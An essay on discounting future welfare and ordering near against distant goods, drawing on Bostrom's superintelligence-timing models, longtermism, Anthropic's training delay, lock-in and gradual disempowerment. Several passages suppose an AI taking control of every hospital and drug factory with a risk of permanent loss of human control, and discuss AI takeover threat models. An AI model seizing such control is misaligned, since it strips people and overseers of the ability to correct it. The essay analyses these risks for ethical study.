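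Economists usually combine the first three reasons in one yearly rate, using a formula they name after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the rate at which a benefit, measured in money, loses value for each year of delay. The first term, δ, covers pure time preference and often the risk that nobody will be around to benefit. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g, and η measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who spends twice as much.

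In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. The economist William Nordhaus, one of his best-known critics, preferred about 5.5 percent. Damage of $1 million a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and less than $5,000 at Nordhaus's.

The growth term fits money better than it fits lives, since someone with twice the income doesn't lose half as much by dying of cancer. For a cure, most of the discount therefore has to come from δ, and small differences in δ matter a great deal:

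| Yearly rate | What a benefit counts for after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |

If future welfare is discounted at 1 percent a year, saving 1,000 people in a century counts for about as much as saving 370 now. Stern used a rate of 0.1 percent, only to account for the chance that humanity would die out, because he thought welfare should not count for less merely because it comes later.

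### Temporal neutrality and its critics

Philosophers call this last view temporal neutrality. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date at which someone lives makes no difference to how much their happiness is worth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. (Three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual death of everything didn't trouble him, because its present value at compound discount was almost nothing.)

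In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where a child cuts herself on it a century later. At an annual discount rate of 1 percent, her injury would count for 37 percent of the same injury today, and it is hard to see what about her could justify this. Parfit accepted that reasons for discounting other than time itself can matter, but he thought we should apply each one directly, because none of them changes steadily with time. For example, we can be surer that nuclear waste will still be dangerous in 500 years than of who will win an election next year.

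The main objection to neutrality is how much it would demand. Suppose people can give up one unit of consumption this year in return for a hundredth of a unit every year forever. With no discounting and no growth, the returns add up without limit, so the sacrifice is always worth making. Every later generation faces the same choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), thought this was too much to ask and concluded that people may give their own generation some priority.

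Arrow's point is a good one, but it supports giving special weight to one's own generation better than it supports discounting future welfare at a yearly rate. A generation that is entitled to favour itself over its descendants still has no obvious reason to care less about people in 2500 than about people in 2400. The case for putting near goods first therefore depends more on who receives the benefits than on when they arrive.

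### Speed or safety?

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by estimating that more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that each of its roughly 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people, and that their lives would be worth living.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of their resources, whereas extinction wastes all of them. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. We can reproduce the figure by assuming that a settled galaxy would last for a billion years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million.

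The argument depends on an impersonal view, on which possible future lives count however they come about. Bostrom used the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, so an extra happy life counts as a gain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, and nobody is worse off for never having existed.

In practice, a person-affecting view mostly leaves out future people. A large policy change alters who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. They can't complain that another policy would have been better for them, because they would not have been born under it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Bostrom concluded that, on a person-affecting view, effects on who will exist give us no general moral reason to act.

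If only people already alive count, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of them. In 2003 Bostrom put this loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, which made preventing extinction very important but not overriding. But he added that new technology might let some of these people live long enough to share in the settlement of the galaxy, and they might gain so much that even a 1 percent chance of doing so would matter. They would then want humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they died. Someone who cares only about them therefore has to balance speed against safety, whereas the total view always puts safety first.

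### The 97 percent test

Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting side of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

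(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

More generally, x must be less than 1 − (years expected without superintelligence ÷ years expected with it). If life after superintelligence is also better, we multiply the years expected with it by how many times better life becomes.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk that passes if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good |
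|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| 60 years | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 42 years | 5 percent | 52 percent |

The last row, which is not Bostrom's, shows how small a benefit can justify a launch under this test. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median expert forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5 percent, though experts think other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, are more likely. Anyone who accepts the 5 percent estimate and applies this test would launch superintelligence to gain two extra years of life per person.

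### How long to wait

In reality people can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year while they wait, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the expected loss from deaths during that year. That loss is roughly 2.5 percent multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed, since people who die waiting lose nothing if the launch would have killed them anyway.

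Solving for the best launch time gives

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, s is the rate of safety progress, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with a 3 percent discount rate |
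|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent | 29 years |
| 5 percent | 9 years | 32 percent | 15 years |
| 10 percent | 9 years | 19 percent | 11 years |
| 20 percent | 7 years | 10 percent | 8 years |
| 50 percent | 4 years | 3 percent | 4 years |

Without discounting, the longest waits are in the middle of the table, where safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of it. When the initial risk is lower, it is often best not to wait at all. At an initial risk of 20 percent, waiting makes sense only if researchers remove more than about 9 percent of the remaining risk each year. At 5 percent, the threshold is about 37 percent.

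These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's assumptions about what matters. At a death rate of 2.5 percent, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the model overstates how many would die in the first few years of delay.

The last column shows that pure time preference can make people more cautious about AI, even though it seems to favour immediate goods. Most of what superintelligence offers them is centuries away, whereas a disaster would take away the next few decades of their lives. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, and the limit in the simple test drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

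Discounting the future shortens the best wait before the launch if life afterward would be much better, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. For example, when safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year, a 3 percent discount rate shortens the best wait from about 8.5 years to 6 if life would be twice as good, but lengthens it from 9 years to 15 if life would be no better.

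Diminishing returns from a longer life also favour caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, so a life 35 times as long is probably not worth 35 times as much to them. With the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple test falls from 97 percent to about 93 percent. A much stronger aversion could lower it to 50 percent, but he finds that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the overall results.

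### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

So far, safety work has progressed steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up when researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. They could test the system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that.

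If he is right, a month's pause just before deployment reduces the risk more than a month's pause today, although both lead to the same number of deaths. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. When he also models safety tests during the pause, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance.

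Bostrom's advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, for which he has no data. It also requires developers who are moving fast to stop when they reach the harbour. He notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for any of them to pause alone. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, governments might exempt military projects, or a brief moratorium might become permanent.

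A medical breakthrough would change the best waiting time before launch much more than any of these refinements. Bostrom considers a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that cuts death rates from ageing by 90 percent. If overall death rates fell by that much, the best wait in the 5 percent row would rise from 9 years to about 53, and the risk at launch would drop from 32 percent to about 3 percent, because people who expected to live longer would have less reason to rush. This is probably the paper's best reason for putting an immediate good first, and it holds on the total view too, provided that developing the treatment doesn't bring dangerous AI closer.

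### Häggström and other critics

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people care about them. Bostrom says that he is taking only the person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere result of a calculation. He also thinks that most people, if offered 1,000 years of life at a high risk of killing everybody, would find the offer absurd. At the very least, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

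Readers of the paper raised similar points. One said that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as healthy years for themselves. The surgery comparison hides this, since a surgeon asks what the patient wants. Another reader proposed a check, which shows that even a modest concern for the future changes the result a great deal. If people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait about 22 years instead of 9 in the 5 percent row, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 percent to 16 percent.

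The same reader compared two deals. The first carries a 97 percent chance that everybody dies and a 3 percent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people are certain to die so that the rest can live that long. The deals are equal under Bostrom's simple test, yet almost everyone would find the second monstrous, even though it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His answer explains why the second deal seems worse, but it doesn't make the first attractive.

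A third group of objections concerned outcomes the model omits. A failed launch might leave people alive under a cruel ruler, which could be worse for them than losing 40 years of life. A successful launch might lengthen the lives of only those who controlled it.

Bostrom replied that the simple test was meant to show only that, on its assumptions, launching at any risk below 97 percent would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The later models include some of what the test leaves out. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a better view, but would not endorse it as the whole truth. According to the paper, its analysis supports no particular policy.

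A paper can reasonably work out what one moral view implies, and critics who treat the test as a recommendation misread it. But the later models don't remove the problem, since in one of them launching is the best choice at a 32 percent risk of extinction. The paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count, so a hurried reader could easily take the analogy as advice.

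### Putting the far future first

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue the opposite in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important choices people now face, the best option overall is close to the best for the far future, because most of its benefits would come then. They reason that there may be vastly more people in the future than there are today, and that some actions today have a small but real chance of affecting nearly all of those future people.

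Greaves and MacAskill give 100 trillion as one of their cautious estimates of the number of people still to come. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. That would save a billion lives on average, or one for every dollar. Handing out malaria nets is among the cheapest known ways to save a life, and charities that do it spend several thousand dollars per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill's argument also relies on preventing catastrophes other than extinction. If an AI kept a bad regime in power forever, it would make life worse for everyone under it, even if the number of people stayed the same.

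Both steps are open to question. One worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that people can't tell what their actions will lead to in the long run. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such unforeseeable effects give no reason to act either way, so we can ignore them. She thought the harder cases were those where we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no sensible way to weigh them.

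Slowing down AI seems to be a case of this kind. It gives safety researchers more time, but it may also let a less careful company take the lead, and some of the ways Bostrom says a pause could backfire are also reasons for cluelessness. But cluelessness doesn't show that near-term benefits matter more. A cure for cancer would also change who is born and how societies develop, so anyone who cares about everyone who will ever live is equally unsure about its total effect. Its near-term benefits are only easier to see. Someone who cares especially about people alive today has a better reason to act on them.

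David Thorstad makes a more mathematical objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If the risk is 20 percent, humanity can expect four more centuries, worth 4v. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the total to 5v, a gain of v. If the risk is 1 percent, the total rises from 99v to 100v, again a gain of v.

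In the second case, people have lowered the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom valued that reduction at more than 10 million years in 2003, but in Thorstad's model it is worth one century. Bostrom's figure assumes that humanity, once safe, will remain so for something like a billion years, while in Thorstad's model the same danger returns every century. The gain is larger if later centuries contain more people, but a constant risk still makes it unlikely that humanity will reach the very distant ones.

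Preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the risk of extinction falls to almost nothing and stays there, as in Ord's existential security. Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for this. If he is right, preventing extinction still matters, since a century of human life is worth a great deal, but its value is comparable to that of other large goods. A longtermist can answer that even a small chance of lasting safety would make the expected value enormous, though the argument then depends on tiny probabilities of vast value.

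### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but still argues for slowing its progress so that safety work can keep up.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered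 whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have had a gap anyway.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so most of its progress continues.

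Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

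If the training delay made every cure arrive two and a half days late, about 425,000 people would die who might otherwise have lived, or roughly one in 20,000 of those now alive. Even if only present people count, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 20,000. On the total view, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Neither calculation helps if a less careful rival uses those days to take the lead.

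The two views differ much more about long delays. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. On the total view, a slowdown lasting decades would be worth it for even a small reduction in risk. If only present people count and the risk is already as low as 5 percent, in Bostrom's model such a slowdown would be worth it only if something else, such as a treatment for ageing, kept them alive in the meantime.

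## Rules for ordering near and distant goods

People who agree about how much future lives count can still disagree about what it means to put near goods first. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Suppose an AI could end it within two years, but only if it controlled every hospital and drug factory in the world. There is a small risk that people could never take that control back, in which case the AI would have a say in almost anything they later wanted to do. If they refuse to give it control, doctors will probably still beat the disease, but it will take decades.

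"Securing near goods first" could mean any of four rules:

| Rule | When the near good comes first |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Always, however small it is and however large the distant good |
| Priority up to a threshold | Until everyone has enough |
| Weighing | When it is worth more than what it puts at risk |
| Sequence | When later goods depend on it |

### Strict priority

Under strict, or lexical, priority, an AI would compare plans by their near goods alone and consider the distant future only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. It would choose to end tuberculosis whether the risk of permanently losing control was 1 percent or 90 percent. Since two plans hardly ever tie exactly, the distant future would almost never affect its choice.

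The rule also doesn't resolve conflicts between near goods. The 2015 list included both curing cancer and letting people make their own decisions, and here the cure threatens the latter. Someone would have to rank the near goods, and the one at the top would then override all the others.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that strict priorities may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain. If a near good, such as a cure, takes priority only when it is certain, the rule never applies, because no cure is certain. If any chance of a near good is enough, the AI must use all its resources to raise the chance of a cure from 99.98 to 99.99 percent. A cut-off avoids both results but creates a paradox. Suppose the AI must never risk an epidemic for the sake of a distant good, but may ignore risks below 1 percent. It may then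 carry out either of two projects that each have a 0.6 percent risk of causing an epidemic, but not both, because their combined risk is about 1.2 percent.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities against this kind of criticism. It starts from the widely shared belief that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for other people's trivial pleasures, however many people would enjoy them. That belief is hard to give up, but it doesn't support putting every near good ahead of every distant one, because the distant goods include people's lives and some near goods are fairly trivial pleasures.

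### Enough

A threshold makes the priority less extreme. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, turns a similar idea into a rule. He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, and sets the threshold at the level of welfare where that compassion would stop. Any non-trivial benefit to people below the threshold takes absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Benefits to people below it count for more if they are larger, if more people share them, and if those people are worse off. Nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it.

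To show why a threshold is needed, Crisp compares two options. One is to relieve the pain of 10 people, raising each from a welfare level of 1 to 51. The other is to give 15,000 people at level 98 a very good chocolate each, raising them to 99. Suppose we favour the badly off by counting the step from 1 to 2 as 100 points and each later step as one point less than the step before. The chocolates still score higher, with 45,000 points against 37,750 for the pain relief. The far future could outweigh today's patients in the same way, since it may contain so many people that a slight improvement for each adds up to more than any cure.

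Crisp's rule prevents this as long as the future people would be well off. If an AI that kept control of the hospitals would leave them comfortable but powerless, the rule favours ending tuberculosis now. If it might leave them in misery, they would be below the threshold too, and their numbers would count. So to apply the rule, we need to know what the world would be like if people lost control.

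The threshold also makes priority change abruptly. If it is set at 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 takes priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is a special reason to help the person who is worst off. Carl Knight, of the University of Glasgow, considers strict priority for "enough" excessive, partly because it leaves out the size of the benefits and the number of people who receive them, and suggests balancing it against other aims. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a version in which the priority shrinks smoothly to nothing as people approach the threshold. This removes the abrupt change but turns the rule into a kind of weighing.

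It is hard to say where the threshold should be. Crisp doubts that it is the point where people's needs are met, since we would still feel compassion for a poor group living among the very rich, even if the poor had everything they needed. If the threshold is a fixed level of welfare, a contented dog may fall below it, and giving the dog better biscuits would then come before relieving the pain of 1,000 people above it, a result Crisp is prepared to take seriously. If people's idea of enough rose as they got richer, they would never reach the threshold, and an AI would in effect be following strict priority.

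### Weighing both on one scale

Suppose ending tuberculosis now is worth 100 and the future that people could otherwise have is worth 10,000. If giving the AI control adds a risk p of losing that future, the cure is worth taking when

100 > p × 10,000, which means p < 1 percent.

At an added risk of 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 50, so taking the cure leaves people 50 ahead. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 200, so taking the cure leaves them 100 behind.

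Losing control might also make the future worse without destroying it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future will then be only 10 percent as good as it could be. On these figures, lowering that 10 percent to 9 would reduce expected value as much as lowering the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 percent to 72. An AI that weighed only the risk of disaster could therefore overlook most of the harm done by its efforts to prevent one.

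MacAskill also allows that people may have special obligations to those now alive, which they should weigh alongside the long-term consequences. Someone who doubled the value of the cure for this reason would accept it at any risk below 2 percent. That makes a difference when the future is worth 10,000, but very little when it is worth far more:

| Worth of the future | Added risk below which the cure wins |
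|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 million | 0.01 percent |
| 1 billion | 0.00001 percent |
| No limit | None |

The last row holds because for any risk, however small, there is a future valuable enough to outweigh the cure. At a risk of one in a billion, it only has to be worth more than 100 billion. If the future's worth has no limit, the near good never wins unless it adds no risk at all, and weighing becomes strict priority for the far future. (If the future's worth is actually infinite, the method breaks down, because 98 percent of infinity is no less than 99.5 percent of it.)

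### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. If the number is large enough, paying him seems worthwhile even though he is almost certainly lying.

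One response is to limit how much value any future can have. If the limit is 1 million, the cure is the better choice whenever the added risk is below 0.01 percent. But in a world already close to the limit, doubling the number of happy lives would add almost no value, so it would not be worth even a slight risk.

Another option is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day. This has the same problem as the cut-off for strict priority. An AI that offered 200 cures, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing the future, could ignore each risk, although together they come to about 1 percent.

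We can also distrust the estimates. Larger claimed effects are usually less likely, and if the chance shrinks faster than the stakes grow, the expected value stays small. Thorstad's doubts about lasting safety are one reason for such distrust. There are also tiny chances on both sides, since refusing the cure might lose the future too, for instance by leaving the world less ready for the next pandemic. Distrusting the estimates is probably the most useful response in practice, and it deals with Yudkowsky's stranger, but it doesn't help when there is good evidence for a small chance.

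Finally, we can accept fanaticism. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that avoiding it means rejecting something plausible. Suppose you are sure of getting something good, and someone offers to make it vastly better if you accept 99% of your current chance of getting it. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 1,000 such trades, your chance is about 1 in 23,000. To avoid this result, you must either refuse one of the trades, although it looks as good as the others, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

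Every response has drawbacks, but some are more worrying than others in a powerful AI. An AI that turned down some good gambles would do less well than it could, whereas one that accepted fanaticism might let living people die because of any theory that contained a large enough number.

### Near goods that keep the choice open

Like Ord's plan, the sequence rule puts near goods first only where later goods depend on them, so it doesn't require near goods to matter more than distant ones. It would give priority to stopping a plague that could bring down governments, but not to curing hay fever, which doesn't prevent people from debating the future. Tuberculosis is a terrible disease, but it doesn't threaten humanity's ability to choose its future, whereas the AI's control of the hospitals might. On this rule, the AI should probably look for another way to end the disease.

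The mathematics comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop land when nobody can undo the development and people will later know more about what the land is worth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may or may not contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and only 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and turning it into farmland later is worth 140 in either case.

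At even odds, someone who promises today to keep the forest forever can expect 190. Someone who waits to find out will keep a valuable forest and farm a worthless one, and so can expect (320 + 140) ÷ 2 = 230. The extra 40 is the option value. In general, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out,

option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning.

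This can't be negative, because someone who has learned more can always make the choice they would have made anyway.

We can treat humanity's final aims in the same way. Suppose there are two possible aims and each is equally likely to be the right one. Pursuing the right aim is worth 100 and pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing, so committing to either now yields 50 on average. If people secure a near good worth 10 and choose later, when they know which aim is right, they can expect 10 + 100s, where s is the chance that the choice survives until then. Waiting wins when

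10 + 100s > 50, which means s > 0.4.

Without the near good, s would have to exceed 0.5.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if people learn by waiting. If they later pick the right aim with probability q, waiting yields 10 + 100 × s × q:

| Chance of picking the right aim later | Waiting wins when s exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.4 |
| 80 percent | 0.5 |
| 50 percent (no better than now) | 0.8 |

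In the last row, people learn nothing, so the near good is their only reason to wait. Anyone who doubts that long reflection would improve people's values should therefore give less weight to option value.

Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, people may have to try something to learn about it. For example, they might learn more from letting AI run one region's hospitals for a year, while keeping enough doctors and managers to take them back, than from another decade of discussion.

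Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that delaying action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Deaths from tuberculosis that occur while others keep their options open are also irreversible. And people can't keep every option open forever. Once groups with different ideals have secured the goods they agree on, they may reach what Forethought describes as a fork, where pursuing one group's ideal rules out the other's.

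### Near goods that spoil later ones

In the example with two aims, a near good worth 10 does more harm than good if securing it lowers s by more than 0.1. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes several ways this could happen. Path-dependence means that outcomes depend on how earlier events happened to go. Lock-in is a strong form of it, after which only a few of the many long-run outcomes that were possible before are at all likely. Society may keep changing after a lock-in, but within a narrower range.

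Longer life is one of the dangerous goods. Death has always removed rulers in the end, and new generations have brought new values. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself to fill the government, the police and the army. Even without such copies, a cure for ageing would let the people then in power stay there for centuries.

To secure peace, two countries could agree to build all their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty, and store copies of the original AI to check that later versions interpret it the same way. This might end war between them, but the treaty could bind them long after both populations had come to regret it.

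A sceptic may object that history has been in constant flux, so the effects of any single choice tend to fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end. His case depends on mechanisms that nobody has yet seen at work, and he doesn't claim to be confident in it. He estimates that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

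In the tuberculosis case, giving the AI control for only 10 years could fail as a safeguard because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to gain 40 more. An AI in charge of the hospitals, or the officials who supervised it, could do much the same. A time limit would help only if enough people outside the system could still run a hospital when the limit expired.

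Near goods can also weaken people without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work, people might become richer and still lose much of their influence, even if every AI did what its owner asked. The growing wealth would make the loss harder to notice.

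Their best existing example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Sharing the profits from AI would give citizens an income but might further weaken their influence over the government. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their living, which would give it leverage over them.

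This is a plausible worry, but the evidence for it is mixed. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many countries, although most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need other citizens to work and staff the police and the army, and no country has yet tried doing without them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. If large numbers of people lost their jobs, they might interrupt this progress, since at first they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies that gained from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

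### Which near goods keep later choices open?

If we judge near goods only by their effect on later choices, they come out in a different order from the one most people would give:

| Near good | Does it keep later choices open? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Yes, more directly than the others | People who can change course can correct their mistakes. The exception is freedom to make permanent choices, such as altering one's own mind so that it can never doubt a religion or party |
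| Health | Mostly | People have to be alive and well to learn and decide. Very long lives for those in power are the main danger |
| Peace | Depends on how people keep it | War can destroy almost every option, but a single dominant power or an unbreakable treaty could close many of them too |
| Wealth | Depends on who controls it | It is useful for nearly any later aim. People who own it can pursue their own aims, but people who receive it as an allowance can lose it |
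| Comfort | Very little | Relief from pain helps people think, but beyond that, comfort adds few options and may leave people less inclined to use those they have |

The sequence rule ranks comfort low because few later goods depend on it, but people may reasonably want comfort for its own sake, and the other three rules could still rank it high.

For health, peace and wealth, the answer depends largely on how the AI supplies them. If an AI designed a better tuberculosis drug that existing factories could make and ordinary doctors could prescribe, s would stay almost unchanged. This route might take five years instead of two, and because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, the delay could lead to over 3 million deaths. Someone who measures both goods on one scale would have to decide whether the smaller risk of losing control was worth that many deaths.
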